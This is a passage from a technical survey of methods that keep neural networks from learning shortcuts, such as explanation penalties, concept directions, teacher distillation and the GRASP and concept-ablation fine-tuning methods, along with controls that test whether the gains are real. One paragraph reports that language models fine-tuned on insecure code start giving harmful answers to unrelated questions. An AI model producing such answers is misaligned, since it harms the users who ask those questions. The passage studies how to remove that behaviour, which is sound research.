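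Suppose one hospital's scanner adds the same brightness s to all nine pixels of the X-ray from the first section, while fluid brightens only the centre pixel. A model with a weight of 5 on the centre pixel and no other weights responds to both fluid and the scanner. At s = 0.3, its log-odds of pneumonia rise by 1.5 even if the lung is healthy. If the other eight pixels each have a weight of −0.625 instead, the model still responds to fluid with a weight of 5, but the scanner adds 5s − 8 · 0.625s = 0 to the log-odds. The scanner's effect cancels because the model compares the lung with its surroundings. An expert might well mark the eight surrounding pixels as irrelevant, since they show no disease, but the penalty would then push training back towards the model that responds to the scanner.

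Colour causes a similar problem. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) describes a network trained on images of handwritten digits in which each digit had its own colour. The network classified every training image correctly, but only 23% of test images, where the colours no longer matched the digits. It classified one zero as a nine because the zero had the colour of the training nines. The Grad-CAM heatmap for this mistake highlighted the zero, which is the region an expert would mark as relevant.

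Text poses a further problem because a language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and an expert cannot interpret any single number on its own. The main response to these problems is to let the expert mark a concept, such as "gray" or "old", instead of a region of the input.

### Marking entries in a table of objects

Stammer and colleagues use a network with two parts. An object finder turns the image into a table with one row per object and columns for its position, shape, size, material and colour. A reasoning network then predicts the class from the table alone. Someone who wants the prediction to ignore colour can mark the colour entries as irrelevant, which they couldn't do by marking a region of the image.

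The attribution of a table entry is its value multiplied by an average gradient. The method computes this average while scaling the whole table from zeros to its actual values. The explanation penalty then applies to the marked entries. A mark can cover one image, all images of a class or the whole dataset, so a single rule such as "never use gray" can replace thousands of masks.

To test this, they generated scenes of simple objects in three classes, with 3,000 training images per class. Scenes in the first class contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always grey in the training and validation images but has a random colour in the test images. In the second class, a small sphere is always metal except in the test images. The third class has no shortcut. A harder version has seven classes, four of them with shortcuts. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent.

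| Network and training | Three classes, validation | Three classes, test | Seven classes, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image network, standard training | 99.6 | 70.3 | 84.5 |
| Image network, corrected heatmaps | 99.7 | 70.8 | 89.3 |
| Object table, standard training | 98.6 | 81.7 | 91.0 |
| Object table, corrected attributions | 100.0 | 91.3 | 95.0 |

Correcting the heatmaps made the image network focus on the right objects, but this barely helped with three classes, because a network that focuses on a cube can still use its colour. Correcting the table entries raised test accuracy by almost ten points. However, the simulated user in this experiment supplied the complete rule for each class, which is far more information than marking something as irrelevant.

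A separate test used only the rule against gray. The rule fixed that shortcut, raising accuracy on the first class from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. If the overall figure is the average of the three classes, accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%.

The approach also depends on an object finder already trained to recognise the concepts, and Stammer and colleagues trained theirs on labelled scenes of the same kind. When they gave the reasoning network the true tables instead of the object finder's output, its test accuracy after correction was nearly perfect, so the object finder's mistakes accounted for much of the remaining error. Nobody has a comparable table for the texture of an X-ray.

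### A concept as a direction in a layer

An ordinary network has no separate variable for colour, but its activations may still vary in a consistent way when colour changes. *Concept Distillation* (Gupta, Saini and Narayanan, 2023) uses this to penalise a network for relying on a concept, without changing the network's design. It builds on concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues developed to measure how sensitive a trained network is to a concept.

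The expert supplies example images instead of masks. For example, to define colour, Gupta and colleagues used patches of plain colour and a contrasting set of random shapes, and 50 to 150 images were enough. They passed both sets through the network up to a chosen layer and fitted a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept direction v is perpendicular to this classifier's boundary, so moving along v makes the activations more like those of the concept images.

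For each training image, they then take the gradient g of the loss with respect to the activations in that layer. The sensitivity to the concept is g·v, and the penalty is the absolute cosine of the angle between the two:

penalty = |g·v| / (‖g‖ · ‖v‖)

Suppose the layer has two units, the concept direction is v = (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient is g = (2, 1). The length of v is 1, so

g·v = 2 · 0.6 + 1 · 0.8 = 2.0

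‖g‖ = √(2² + 1²) = 2.24

penalty = 2.0 / 2.24 = 0.89

The part of the gradient along the concept direction is 2.0 · (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and the rest is (0.8, −0.6). If training removed the first part and kept the second, the penalty would be zero, but both units would still affect the loss. A mask over either unit couldn't achieve this.

The cosine has an advantage over the plain sensitivity when the network is confident. If the gradient shrinks to a hundredth of its size, the sensitivity falls to 0.02 but the penalty stays at 0.89. However, the network can also lower the penalty by becoming more sensitive to everything else. If the second part of the gradient grows tenfold to (8, −6), the penalty falls to 0.20, while the sensitivity to the concept is still 2.0.

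In their best version, Gupta and colleagues replace the ordinary loss in this calculation with a prototype loss. They group the activations of each class into clusters and measure the average squared distance from an image's activations to the centres of its class's clusters. The gradient of this loss with respect to the activations is twice the difference between the activations and the average of those centres. It doesn't depend on the later layers, so the method penalises differences from that average along the concept direction, whether or not they affect the output.

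### The network's own idea of a concept may be wrong

If all red training images are zeros, a network may never learn to represent red separately from the shape of a zero. Gupta and colleagues therefore take the concept direction from a teacher, a large network called DINO that was already trained on many ordinary images. A small network translates the teacher's activations into those of the network they want to correct. Plain red images had a cosine of 0.287 with the translated direction for red. Their cosine with the direction from the biased network itself was −0.023, so that direction did not represent red.

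They tested the method on the coloured digits from the CDEP experiments, whose colours were inverted at test time, on digits whose texture matched the class in training, and on Decoy MNIST. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Coloured digits | Textured digits | Decoy MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.1 | 11.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.1 | 11.4 | 99.0 |
| CDEP | 31.0 | 10.2 | 97.2 |
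| Concept penalty, no teacher | 27.0 | 38.7 | 87.5 |
| Concept penalty, with teacher | 41.8 | 48.8 | 98.6 |
| With teacher and a pixel-level penalty | 50.9 | 56.6 | 99.0 |

The concept penalty is clearly better than the pixel-level methods when the shortcut covers the digit itself, but offers no benefit when the shortcut is a square in the corner. Even the best network misclassifies about half of the coloured digits. Converting the images to gray would remove the colour completely, so this experiment is useful mainly as a test for shortcuts that are harder to remove.

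Age was such a shortcut for a network trained to tell women from men in face photographs. All the women in the training data were young and all the men were old, while the test data had old women and young men. The concept penalty cut a measure of the network's sensitivity to age from 0.78 to 0.13, but accuracy rose only from 56.9% to 63.0%, and guessing would give 50%. A rival method that needs no concept direction reached 61.3%, with a spread of more than three points between runs.

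The teacher must have learned the concept but not the bias. Gupta and colleagues trained a small teacher on the coloured digits. The corrected network scored 40.5% when 5% of the teacher's images had the misleading colours and 23.2% when 90% did, which is worse than using no teacher. A teacher trained on ordinary gray digits had no bias but had not learned colour, and the corrected network scored 23.6% with it.

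### Learning from a teacher without the shortcut

An expert who cannot name the shortcut may still be able to assemble a small set of images without it. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) trains a specialist teacher model on such a set and uses it to guide a student model that learns from a much larger set with the shortcut.

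They attach probes to several layers of each network. Each probe averages its layer's activations and converts them into a probability of disease with a single linear step. The student's loss is the usual cross-entropy plus a term that grows as its probes and final output diverge from the teacher's on the same image. After each pass over the data, they freeze the student and refit its probes to its updated activations. The expert doesn't mark any part of an image. Instead, confidence from the student where the teacher is uncertain is treated as a sign that the student reached its answer too easily.

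The probes also show where in the network a shortcut takes effect. Boland and colleagues added shortcuts to X-rays with and without a collapsed lung. One was diffuse, faint random noise on every pixel that was meant to imitate differences between scanners. The other was localised, a small square in a fixed or random place. The probes became far too confident in the earliest layers of networks that relied on the noise, but only in later layers with the squares. Recognising a square takes more processing than detecting noise, which is a simple pattern that a few small filters can pick up.

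They then measured the gap between the share of sick patients the network found when the shortcut was present and the share it found when the shortcut was absent. The table gives this gap in percentage points for networks trained on images where the shortcut always matched the disease. The skin images come from ISIC.

| Training | X-rays, noise | X-rays, fixed square | X-rays, moving square | Skin, noise | Skin, fixed square |
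|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, clean images | 13.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 40.9 | 5.6 |
| Standard, images with the shortcut | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 77.7 |
| Teacher guides final output only | 83.1 | 66.2 | 42.4 | 81.3 | 61.7 |
| Teacher guides earlier layers too | 37.7 | 7.9 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 3.4 |

(The table omits the moving square on skin images because the published comparison of layers repeats the X-ray figures in that column, probably by mistake.)

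A gap of 100 points means the network found every sick patient with the shortcut and none without it. Guiding only the final output left most of this gap, so the method depends on guiding earlier layers too. Boland and colleagues got similar results when they guided 5 of the 17 intermediate layers instead of all 17.

Noise on X-rays was the hardest case, leaving a gap of 38 points, which varied widely between runs. Boland and colleagues suspect that the noise also destroys fine texture that the network needs. On clean X-rays, the student trained with noise reached an AUC of 0.741, close to the 0.754 of a network trained on clean images. A network trained on the noisy images in the standard way reached 0.491. The student had therefore learned to recognise the disease, even though noise still affected its answers.

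For diffuse shortcuts such as noise, much of the benefit seems to come from discouraging early confidence, and may have little to do with what the teacher has learned. In another comparison, the researchers removed the teacher and pushed the student's probes towards 50% probability. When the shortcut was noise, this reduced the gap to 35.1 points on X-rays and 3.6 on skin images, about as well as the specialist teacher did, although AUC was lower. When the shortcut was the moving square on X-rays, the gap was 14.0 points without a teacher and 3.4 with one.

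The main experiments used 20% of the data for the teacher, but 56 skin images were enough to reduce the gap substantially. The method also depends on how clean the teacher's images are. Boland and colleagues tested this by putting the shortcut back into a few of the teacher's images of sick patients. The moving square did little harm even when it appeared in 15% of them, but noise and the fixed square made the student noticeably worse when they appeared in 5%. Diffuse shortcuts are also harder to screen out, because an expert can spot a square and discard the image but may not see faint noise. She would have to select images using other information, such as which scanner took them.

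All of these shortcuts were artificial. The most realistic test used synthetic brain scans in which a subtle deformation matched the disease label in 65% of cases, in both the training and validation data. The teacher reduced the gap there too, but it remained larger than for a network trained without the deformation.

### Marks on words

When the shortcut in a text is a particular word, an expert can mark that word much as she would mark a region of an image. Ghitu and colleagues tested this with Decoy IMDB, a set of 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative. They put the word "spielberg" at the start of every positive training review and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. They inserted one of the two words at random in the test reviews.

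The method penalises the size of the whole gradient of the loss with respect to the marked words' embeddings, so the expert never has to judge the individual numbers in an embedding. It was applied to BERT, a pretrained language model that is small by current standards.

R4, which penalises the largest gradient near each example, needs a different definition of "near" for text, because a slightly altered embedding usually doesn't correspond to any word. Ghitu and colleagues replace marked words with other words from a list of known shortcuts. Rand-R4 makes these replacements at random several times and keeps the largest gradients. Adv-R4 goes through the marked words one by one, each time choosing the replacement that gives the largest gradient. The table gives accuracy in per cent with standard deviations across runs.

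| Training | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 50.0 ± 0.0 | 0.1 ± 0.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 71.4 ± 2.3 | 64.7 ± 19.7 |
| Smoothed gradient penalty | 74.0 ± 3.8 | 68.6 ± 25.3 |
| Rand-R4 | 78.2 ± 3.6 | 74.0 ± 5.4 |
| Adv-R4 | 86.8 ± 2.7 | 83.0 ± 12.3 |

The scores for standard training are those expected of a model that uses only the added word, which is right when the word matches the review and wrong otherwise. Adv-R4's lead in average accuracy is large compared with the variation between runs, but its worst-group accuracy is much less certain. The gradient penalty may do worse partly because in this experiment it uses the gradient of the loss, which shrinks as the model becomes confident.

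A tone or a topic can't be deleted from a text the way individual words can. *CURE* (Kocak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) deals with topics, such as food, that a model wrongly associates with positive reviews. It trains a small network to remove the topic from the model's representation of a text, so that a topic classifier can no longer identify it. A second network reconstructs the original representation from the stripped one, which prevents the first from discarding everything. These aims conflict, because a perfect reconstruction is possible only if the topic is still there in a form the classifier can't detect. A further step trains the sentiment model to treat the original and stripped versions alike.

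Kocak and colleagues report F1 gains of about 10 points on film reviews and 2 on business reviews. They call the method unsupervised because nobody annotates shortcuts by hand, but GPT-4o, a large language model, labelled the topic of each text. They also note that some concepts should be kept. For example, most humorous film reviews in their data are positive, and humour may be real evidence of a reviewer's opinion.

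### Choosing concepts when fine-tuning large language models

For large language models, the closest equivalent to an expert's mark is a direction that a person has examined and judged unwanted. The evidence so far comes from research on unwanted changes in a model's general behaviour. It doesn't show whether a doctor or lawyer could choose a concept and make a model more accurate where a shortcut fails.

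In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes and uses for comparison. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. The method first fine-tunes the model normally and compares its activations before and after. It then extracts the main directions in which they changed, and a person can interpret these directions and select the ones that represent the unwanted concept. Finally, the method fine-tunes the original model again while removing those directions from its activations h at selected layers:

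h ← h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are the unwanted directions, at right angles to each other and each of length 1. With the single direction (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example, activations of (2, 1) become (0.8, −0.6). The directions are removed only during training, so the finished model has all its activations again but could not learn the task through the unwanted concept.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) objects that removing a concept during training can lower performance, because the model may need it for the task itself. Its method, GRASP, restricts how the weights can change and leaves the activations alone. GRASP fine-tunes a model once, finds the strongest pattern in the change to each weight matrix, discards that model and fine-tunes again from the start. In the second run, it removes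 the part of every gradient that would add to these patterns, so the model keeps what it had learned about the concept before fine-tuning.

One test of GRASP used a known side effect of fine-tuning, in which a model that learns to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. In a model with 32 billion parameters, GRASP removed all the harmful answers and kept 98% of the performance on the coding task. It cut harmful answers to about a fifth in a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, and more than halved the political drift of a model trained on right-leaning financial advice.

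GRASP needs no marks because it assumes that the unwanted concept causes the strongest change. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that a concept that is surprising under the model produces larger gradients than a varied task does, and that if this assumption fails, the method correctly identifies nothing. But the algorithm always removes the strongest pattern, even if that pattern is part of the task. This risk should be taken seriously because *Inoculation Adapters* warns that after fine-tuning on data with both a wanted and an unwanted trait, some of the leading directions would represent the wanted one. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that a domain expert could inspect the patterns and decide which to remove.

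## Do the gains come from ignoring the marked regions?

An explanation penalty can raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to the marked regions. Any extra term in the loss also regularises the model, so the model fits the training data less closely. If the data contain a shortcut, this looser fit can make the model rely on it less, even when the penalty applies to other regions.

The nine-pixel X-ray example shows how large this effect can be. The bad model, with a weight of 4 on the tag and 1 on the lung, gives a sick patient at a hospital without tags an 18% probability of pneumonia. If training penalises every weight equally, the weights become 2.5 and 2.5 and the probability rises to 50%. If training penalises only the tag, the probability rises to 92%. A study that compared only the bad model with the tag-penalised one would attribute the whole 74-point gain to the expert's mark, although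 the equal penalty achieves 32 of those points without any marks.

### Two methods that reward looking in the right place

The best-known test of this problem comes from visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a photograph. Such models often ignore the photograph. In one common dataset, about 40% of the training questions that begin with "what sport" have the answer "tennis", so a model can do well on these questions by always answering "tennis". The VQA-CP dataset exposes this shortcut by rearranging the questions so that the most common answers differ between training and test.

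Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, used human attention to make models rely on the picture. In an earlier project, people had sharpened the parts of blurred photographs that they needed to answer each question. The resulting attention maps covered about 6% of the data. The model works with a list of objects a detector has found, and HINT gives each object two scores. The human score compares the average attention inside the object's box with the average outside it. The network score is the sum of the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the object's features. HINT finds every pair of objects that the two scores rank in opposite orders, and adds the gap between their network scores to the loss.

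Suppose the question is about the colour of some bananas. The human scores are 0.8 for the bananas, 0.5 for the market stall and 0.3 for a sign, and the network scores are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. The network should score the bananas highest, but it scores them 0.3 below the stall and 0.1 below the sign, so the loss is 0.4. The stall and the sign are in the right order, so that pair adds nothing to the loss.

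Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, noticed that a model can rely on the right object and still give the wrong answer. Asked what a man is eating, their baseline model relied on the banana in his hand but answered "hot dog", which was the more frequent answer in training. Their method, SCR, has two loss terms. The first uses a set of six objects that people consider important, and penalises the model if the correct answer is more sensitive to an object outside the set than to the most influential one inside it. The second takes up to five wrong answers that the model ranks above the correct one, and reduces their sensitivity to that same influential object.

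Both methods raised test accuracy on VQA-CP, from 39.5% to 46.7% for HINT and from 39.7% to 49.5% for SCR. When Wu and Mooney chose the important objects for SCR automatically, by matching nouns in the question and answer to detected objects, accuracy was still 48.5%, even though these sets contained only a little over half of the objects in the human sets. SCR therefore gained almost nine points without human explanations, and using them added about one more.

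### Random cues work as well as human ones

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated both experiments with cues that should have been useless. They inverted the human scores, so that the least relevant objects became the most relevant. They also tried replacing the scores with random numbers between 0 and 1, either fixed throughout training or redrawn on each pass over the data. The table gives percentage accuracy on VQA-CP, averaged over five runs. The last two columns split test accuracy by question type and omit questions about numbers, on which every method scored below 15%.

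| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Yes/no questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.0 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 |
| HINT, human cues | 73.9 | 48.2 | 65.2 | 47.5 |
| HINT, inverted cues | 71.2 | 48.0 | 67.2 | 47.1 |
| HINT, fixed random cues | 72.0 | 48.1 | 66.9 | 46.9 |
| HINT, new random cues each pass | 71.9 | 48.1 | 67.1 | 46.9 |
| SCR, human cues | 75.9 | 49.1 | 70.3 | 48.0 |
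| SCR, inverted cues | 75.7 | 49.2 | 73.4 | 46.4 |
| SCR, fixed random cues | 70.0 | 49.1 | 74.7 | 45.1 |
| SCR, new random cues each pass | 69.6 | 49.2 | 74.7 | 45.1 |
| Regulariser without cues | 78.0 | 48.9 | 69.8 | 47.8 |

The type of cue changed test accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Models trained with human cues and models trained with useless ones were also both right or both wrong on about 90% of the questions.

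Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to forgetting. "No" is a more common answer than "yes" in the training data, but less common in the test data. Suppose the correct answer to a test question is "yes", and the wording of the question contributes −2 to the model's log-odds of "yes" while the picture contributes +1. The total is −1, so the model answers "no". If fine-tuning disturbs the network enough to shrink the wording's contribution to −0.5, the total becomes +0.5 and the model correctly answers "yes", although it uses the picture no better than before. Two findings fit this account: training accuracy falls by 8 to 14 points, and the gains are concentrated in yes/no questions.

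To test the idea directly, they built a regulariser that uses no cues. The network gives every possible answer a score between 0 and 1, and the new loss is

loss = BCE(scores, correct answers) + λ · BCE(scores, 0)

where BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for such scores. The second term pulls every score towards zero, including that of the correct answer. Applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, it raised test accuracy to 48.9%, more than HINT achieved with human attention maps.

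This regulariser's success is slightly puzzling. If an answer is correct a fraction y of the time, the score that minimises the loss is y/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, all scores would halve and the highest-ranked answer would stay the same, so a network flexible enough to minimise the loss exactly would answer as before. The gain therefore probably comes from the way the extra term disturbs the network during training. Shrestha and colleagues trained with the term for only eight passes through the data.

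The human cues were not completely without effect. Compared with SCR with random cues, SCR with human cues scored more than four points lower on yes/no questions but almost three points higher on the "other" questions. Even there, it was only 0.8 points better than standard training and practically equal to the regulariser without cues. On VQAv2, the original dataset in which training and test answers have similar frequencies, HINT lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3% with human cues and to about 59.5% with random ones. Correct cues seem to have limited the damage a little. (Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a small gain on VQAv2, but on that dataset they also kept training on questions without attention maps.)

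Shrestha and colleagues also measured how many correct answers were properly grounded, meaning that the object the answer was most sensitive to was among the three that people considered most relevant. Even with human cues, only 29.8% of HINT's correct answers and 19.8% of SCR's met this standard. Human cues raised the rank correlation between human scores and HINT's network scores from 0.01 to 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement, and random cues raised it to between 0.05 and 0.06.

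Because these figures are low, the experiment shows only that HINT and SCR gained accuracy without making models rely much on the right objects. It doesn't show what would happen if a method did make models rely on them.

### How far the result carries over

The shortcut in VQA-CP is in the wording of the question, but people marked parts of the picture. Even a perfect mark would not cover the shortcut, so the model would stop relying on it only if the picture became more useful. By contrast, a mask over a grey square or a hospital tag covers the shortcut itself. HINT and SCR also reward reliance on relevant objects, while the penalties in most of the earlier sections punish reliance on irrelevant inputs.

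Experiments with planted squares suggest that the placement of the marks can matter a great deal. When Friedrich and colleagues moved the marks to an empty edge of the image, the gradient penalty lost most of its benefit, but CDEP kept nearly all of its benefit on Decoy MNIST. The doubt about whether gains come from ignoring the marked regions therefore applies to some explanation penalties and not others, and only an experiment can show which.

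*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022), a later paper on visual question answering, also found a method that passes the test. The method adds four terms based on human marks to the ordinary loss. Two train the model to answer correctly when given only the important objects and to be unsure when given only the unimportant ones. The other two train its attributions to match the human scores and to be zero for unimportant objects.

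They tested it on computer-generated scenes with exact masks (CLEVR-XAI), on photographs with generated questions (GQA), and on photographs with the attention maps that HINT used (VQA-HAT). The table gives percentage accuracy on test data where the usual answers had shifted.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Random objects hidden, no marks | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
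| HINT's ranking loss | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| SCR-style ranking loss | 37.3 | 31.6 | 28.3 |
| Gradient penalty on unimportant objects | 37.5 | 32.0 | 28.7 |
| VisFIS | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS with random marks | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

VisFIS is clearly better with human marks than with random ones. Part of this gap arises because random marks teach the model to be unsure when the objects it needs are visible, so the first two rows are a fairer comparison. With human marks, VisFIS beats the better of those two by 4.7 points on CLEVR-XAI, 3.1 on GQA and 1.9 on VQA-HAT. The human marks therefore help, but by less than the comparison with random marks alone would suggest.

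The same experiments give less support for using a penalty on irrelevant inputs by itself. Ying and colleagues' version of that penalty raised accuracy on the shifted CLEVR-XAI data from 36.8% to 38.9%, while hiding random objects, which needs no marks, reached 39.1%. Ying and colleagues also measured how often predictions stayed the same when they added unimportant objects to a scene that contained only important ones. The penalty should have increased this share but slightly reduced it, from 77.9% to 76.3%.

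Reich and Schultz (2024) argue in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* that such tests are unfair to the methods. The model receives the detector's list of objects instead of the photograph, and in their GQA data this list contained all the information needed for only 30% of the training questions. Researchers had also chosen the important objects by location alone. On average they chose 5.4 objects per question, but only 2.6 matched the right object in name and attributes, so about half of the "human" cues were wrong.

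Reich and Schultz corrected the object lists used in training, then tested on questions whose lists were complete. With shifted answers, accuracy was 62.5% without any cues, 64.2% with HINT, 64.3% with SCR and 68.8% with VisFIS. VisFIS fell to 66.4% with the looser cues chosen by location, so the content of the cues mattered. Under the usual conditions, HINT and SCR had scored slightly below the baseline.

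This comparison of exact and loose cues is informative, but it doesn't replace a test with random cues. The corrections also relied on information that a working system would not have, and they brought no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT, where the annotations were poorer. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024), by the same researchers, adds that models can exploit shortcuts in the shifted test sets too, which would weaken any link between accuracy on those sets and use of the right objects.

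### Medical scans without a known shortcut

In medical images, Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, used a doctor's outline of a lesion and penalised gradients outside it. Their loss is

loss = cross-entropy + ‖(1 − m) · ∂|ŷ₁ − ŷ₀|/∂x‖

where m is 1 inside the lesion and 0 elsewhere, and ŷ₁ and ŷ₀ are the network's outputs for "diseased" and "healthy". Using the difference between the outputs spares inputs that raise or lower both equally and so don't affect the diagnosis.

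Each experiment used only 64 or 128 training images and was repeated with 20 random seeds. The table gives the average AUC on test images, with standard deviations.

| Scans | Training images | Standard training | GradMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 128 | 0.809 ± 0.042 | 0.836 ± 0.017 |
| Pancreas tumours | 128 | 0.776 ± 0.019 | 0.783 ± 0.018 |
| Brain tumours | 128 | 0.826 ± 0.026 | 0.798 ± 0.019 |
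| Heart | 64 | 0.864 ± 0.032 | 0.877 ± 0.031 |

Simpson and colleagues report an improvement of 1 to 4%, but on brain tumours the AUC fell by as much as it rose on liver scans. Relative to the variation between runs, this fall is the clearest of the four changes, at nearly four standard errors. The gain on the liver is between two and three, and the other two are little more than one. (The two brain figures may have been printed in the wrong order, but nothing in the text indicates it.)

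Even the gain on liver scans can't show that the network stopped using a shortcut, because nobody had identified one in these images and there was no test set where a shortcut would fail. Almost any regulariser also helps when the training set is small, and the researchers chose these training set sizes because GradMask first showed an improvement at them. A random outline of the same size might have helped as much, but they did not try one.

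### When attributions and accuracy part ways

Several of the same researchers then tested the method on data with known shortcuts. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), Viviano, Simpson and colleagues began by assuming that a model which generalises well has attributions in the right places, but came to doubt this.

In the first of three datasets, a network had to tell whether an artificial image contained one cross or two, while a small box in a bottom corner revealed the answer. The second combined chest X-rays from two institutions, and the task was to recognise an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one institution. The third contained X-rays taken from the front or the back, and 90% of the training images with pneumonia had the same view. The test sets reversed each pattern, so a network that relied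 on the shortcut would do worse than guessing.

The masks marked the relevant regions, and everything outside them counted as irrelevant. The masks for the crosses were exact. For the enlarged hearts, the researchers used a circular mask that excluded the edges, where images from different institutions differed visibly. For pneumonia, experts had drawn boxes around the signs of disease.

Besides the gradient penalty and GradMask, the study includes three other methods that use the masks, all of which rely on a copy of the image with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. "Shuffled background" trains the network only on these copies and tests it on normal images. ActDiff shows the network both versions and penalises the distance between the activations they produce in a late layer. The adversarial method trains a second network to use those activations to distinguish the two versions, and trains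 the first network to make them indistinguishable.

The table gives average AUC over ten runs. "Reversed" means the shortcut indicated the wrong label in the test data, and "none" means neither the training nor the test data contained it. For the reversed condition, overlap compares the mask with an equal number of pixels that have the largest input gradients. It is the area they share divided by their combined area.

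| Training | Institution: reversed | Overlap | None | View: reversed | Overlap | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled background | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
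| Gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

Networks with better attributions also generalised better on the artificial images, but not on the X-rays. For pneumonia, ActDiff raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while slightly reducing the overlap between attributions and the experts' boxes. GradMask had the best overlap but did no better than guessing. For enlarged hearts, training with shuffled backgrounds gave the best AUC but made attributions slightly worse.

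Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not have a particular location in the image. This is plausible here, because in the X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, most parts of an image were enough to identify the hospital. Clues to the institution must therefore have remained inside the circle, and a network that ignored everything outside it could still use them. The weak link doesn't show that ignoring a marked shortcut is useless, because these masks marked only part of the shortcut. Attributions can also change while predictions stay the same, so overlap is an imperfect measure of what a network ignores.

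The marks probably contributed little to the largest gain in the table. In an appendix, the researchers searched again for the best ActDiff settings and allowed much smaller penalties. On the pneumonia data, the best strength was about 10⁻¹², which gave a higher AUC (0.71) than the original strength of 1.6. They suspect that ActDiff is a powerful regulariser on these images even at tiny strengths. But a term multiplied by one trillionth can hardly influence training, so some other difference between the two set-ups must explain most of the rise from 0.20.

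The gains may come from ActDiff's learning rate, which was almost 600 times lower than in standard training. However, the search for standard training covered the same range of learning rates and did not select a low one. Passing the shuffled copies through the network may also have been enough to produce the gains. Networks of this kind store running averages of their activations and use them to rescale new inputs, and the copies would change those averages even with a penalty of zero. Running ActDiff with a penalty strength of exactly zero would have shown whether the penalty mattered.

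The study's finding on the gradient penalty is also uncertain. Penalty strengths from 0.0001 to 10 were tried, and the one selected on both X-ray datasets with a shortcut was 0.0001, which nearly switches the penalty off. Ross and colleagues used 1,000 in most of their experiments. These strengths aren't directly comparable because the images and networks differ, but the pneumonia results look like those of a network trained without a penalty.

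All these settings were chosen using validation data in which the shortcut was already reversed. When Viviano and colleagues gave the validation data the same shortcut as the training data and set every penalty's strength to 1, ActDiff's test AUC on pneumonia was 0.33, compared with 0.37 for standard training. GradMask still did better than standard training on enlarged hearts (0.74 against 0.64), but training on shuffled backgrounds reached 0.78 without any penalty.

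### Controls that separate the explanations

Researchers can tell the two explanations apart with four comparisons, because each explanation predicts a different result.

| Control | If the model has learned to ignore the shortcut | If the penalty only regularises |
|---|---|---|
| Marks of equal area that miss the shortcut | Most of the gain disappears | The gain remains |
| Altering the marked region at test time | Predictions stay the same | Predictions change |
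| An equally strong penalty on all inputs | The gain is smaller | The gain is similar |
| Training data without the shortcut | No gain | A gain may remain |

Random marks can hit the shortcut by chance. In Decoy MNIST, a randomly placed 4×4-pixel square touches the grey square in 2.6% of images, or about 1,280 out of 50,000. Ross and colleagues needed far fewer marked images than that to change which rule a network learned, so even random marks could contain useful information. A cleaner test uses marks deliberately placed away from the shortcut.

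Inverting a mask is a stricter test, but it changes the mask's area. The grey square covers 2% of the image, so the inverted mask covers 98%, and the penalty acts on many more gradients. To make the comparison fair, developers would have to lower the penalty's strength or mark a random region of the same size outside the square. If the marks work as intended, penalising everything except the square should push the network to rely on the square and make test accuracy worse than with no penalty.

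The most direct way to measure reliance is to alter the marked region at test time. Replacing a tag with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis is better than painting it black, because the altered image still looks like a real one. If the predictions change, the network uses the tag, whatever its attributions show. But a regulariser might also have reduced reliance on the tag, so this test can't establish why accuracy rose, and the comparison with misplaced marks is still needed.

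It is hard to decide when a uniform penalty is as strong as one limited to the marked regions. One option is to tune each penalty separately with the same number of trials and compare the best results. Another is to choose strengths that lower training accuracy by the same amount. Both are fairer than using the same λ, which would make the uniform penalty much larger in total because it covers the whole image.

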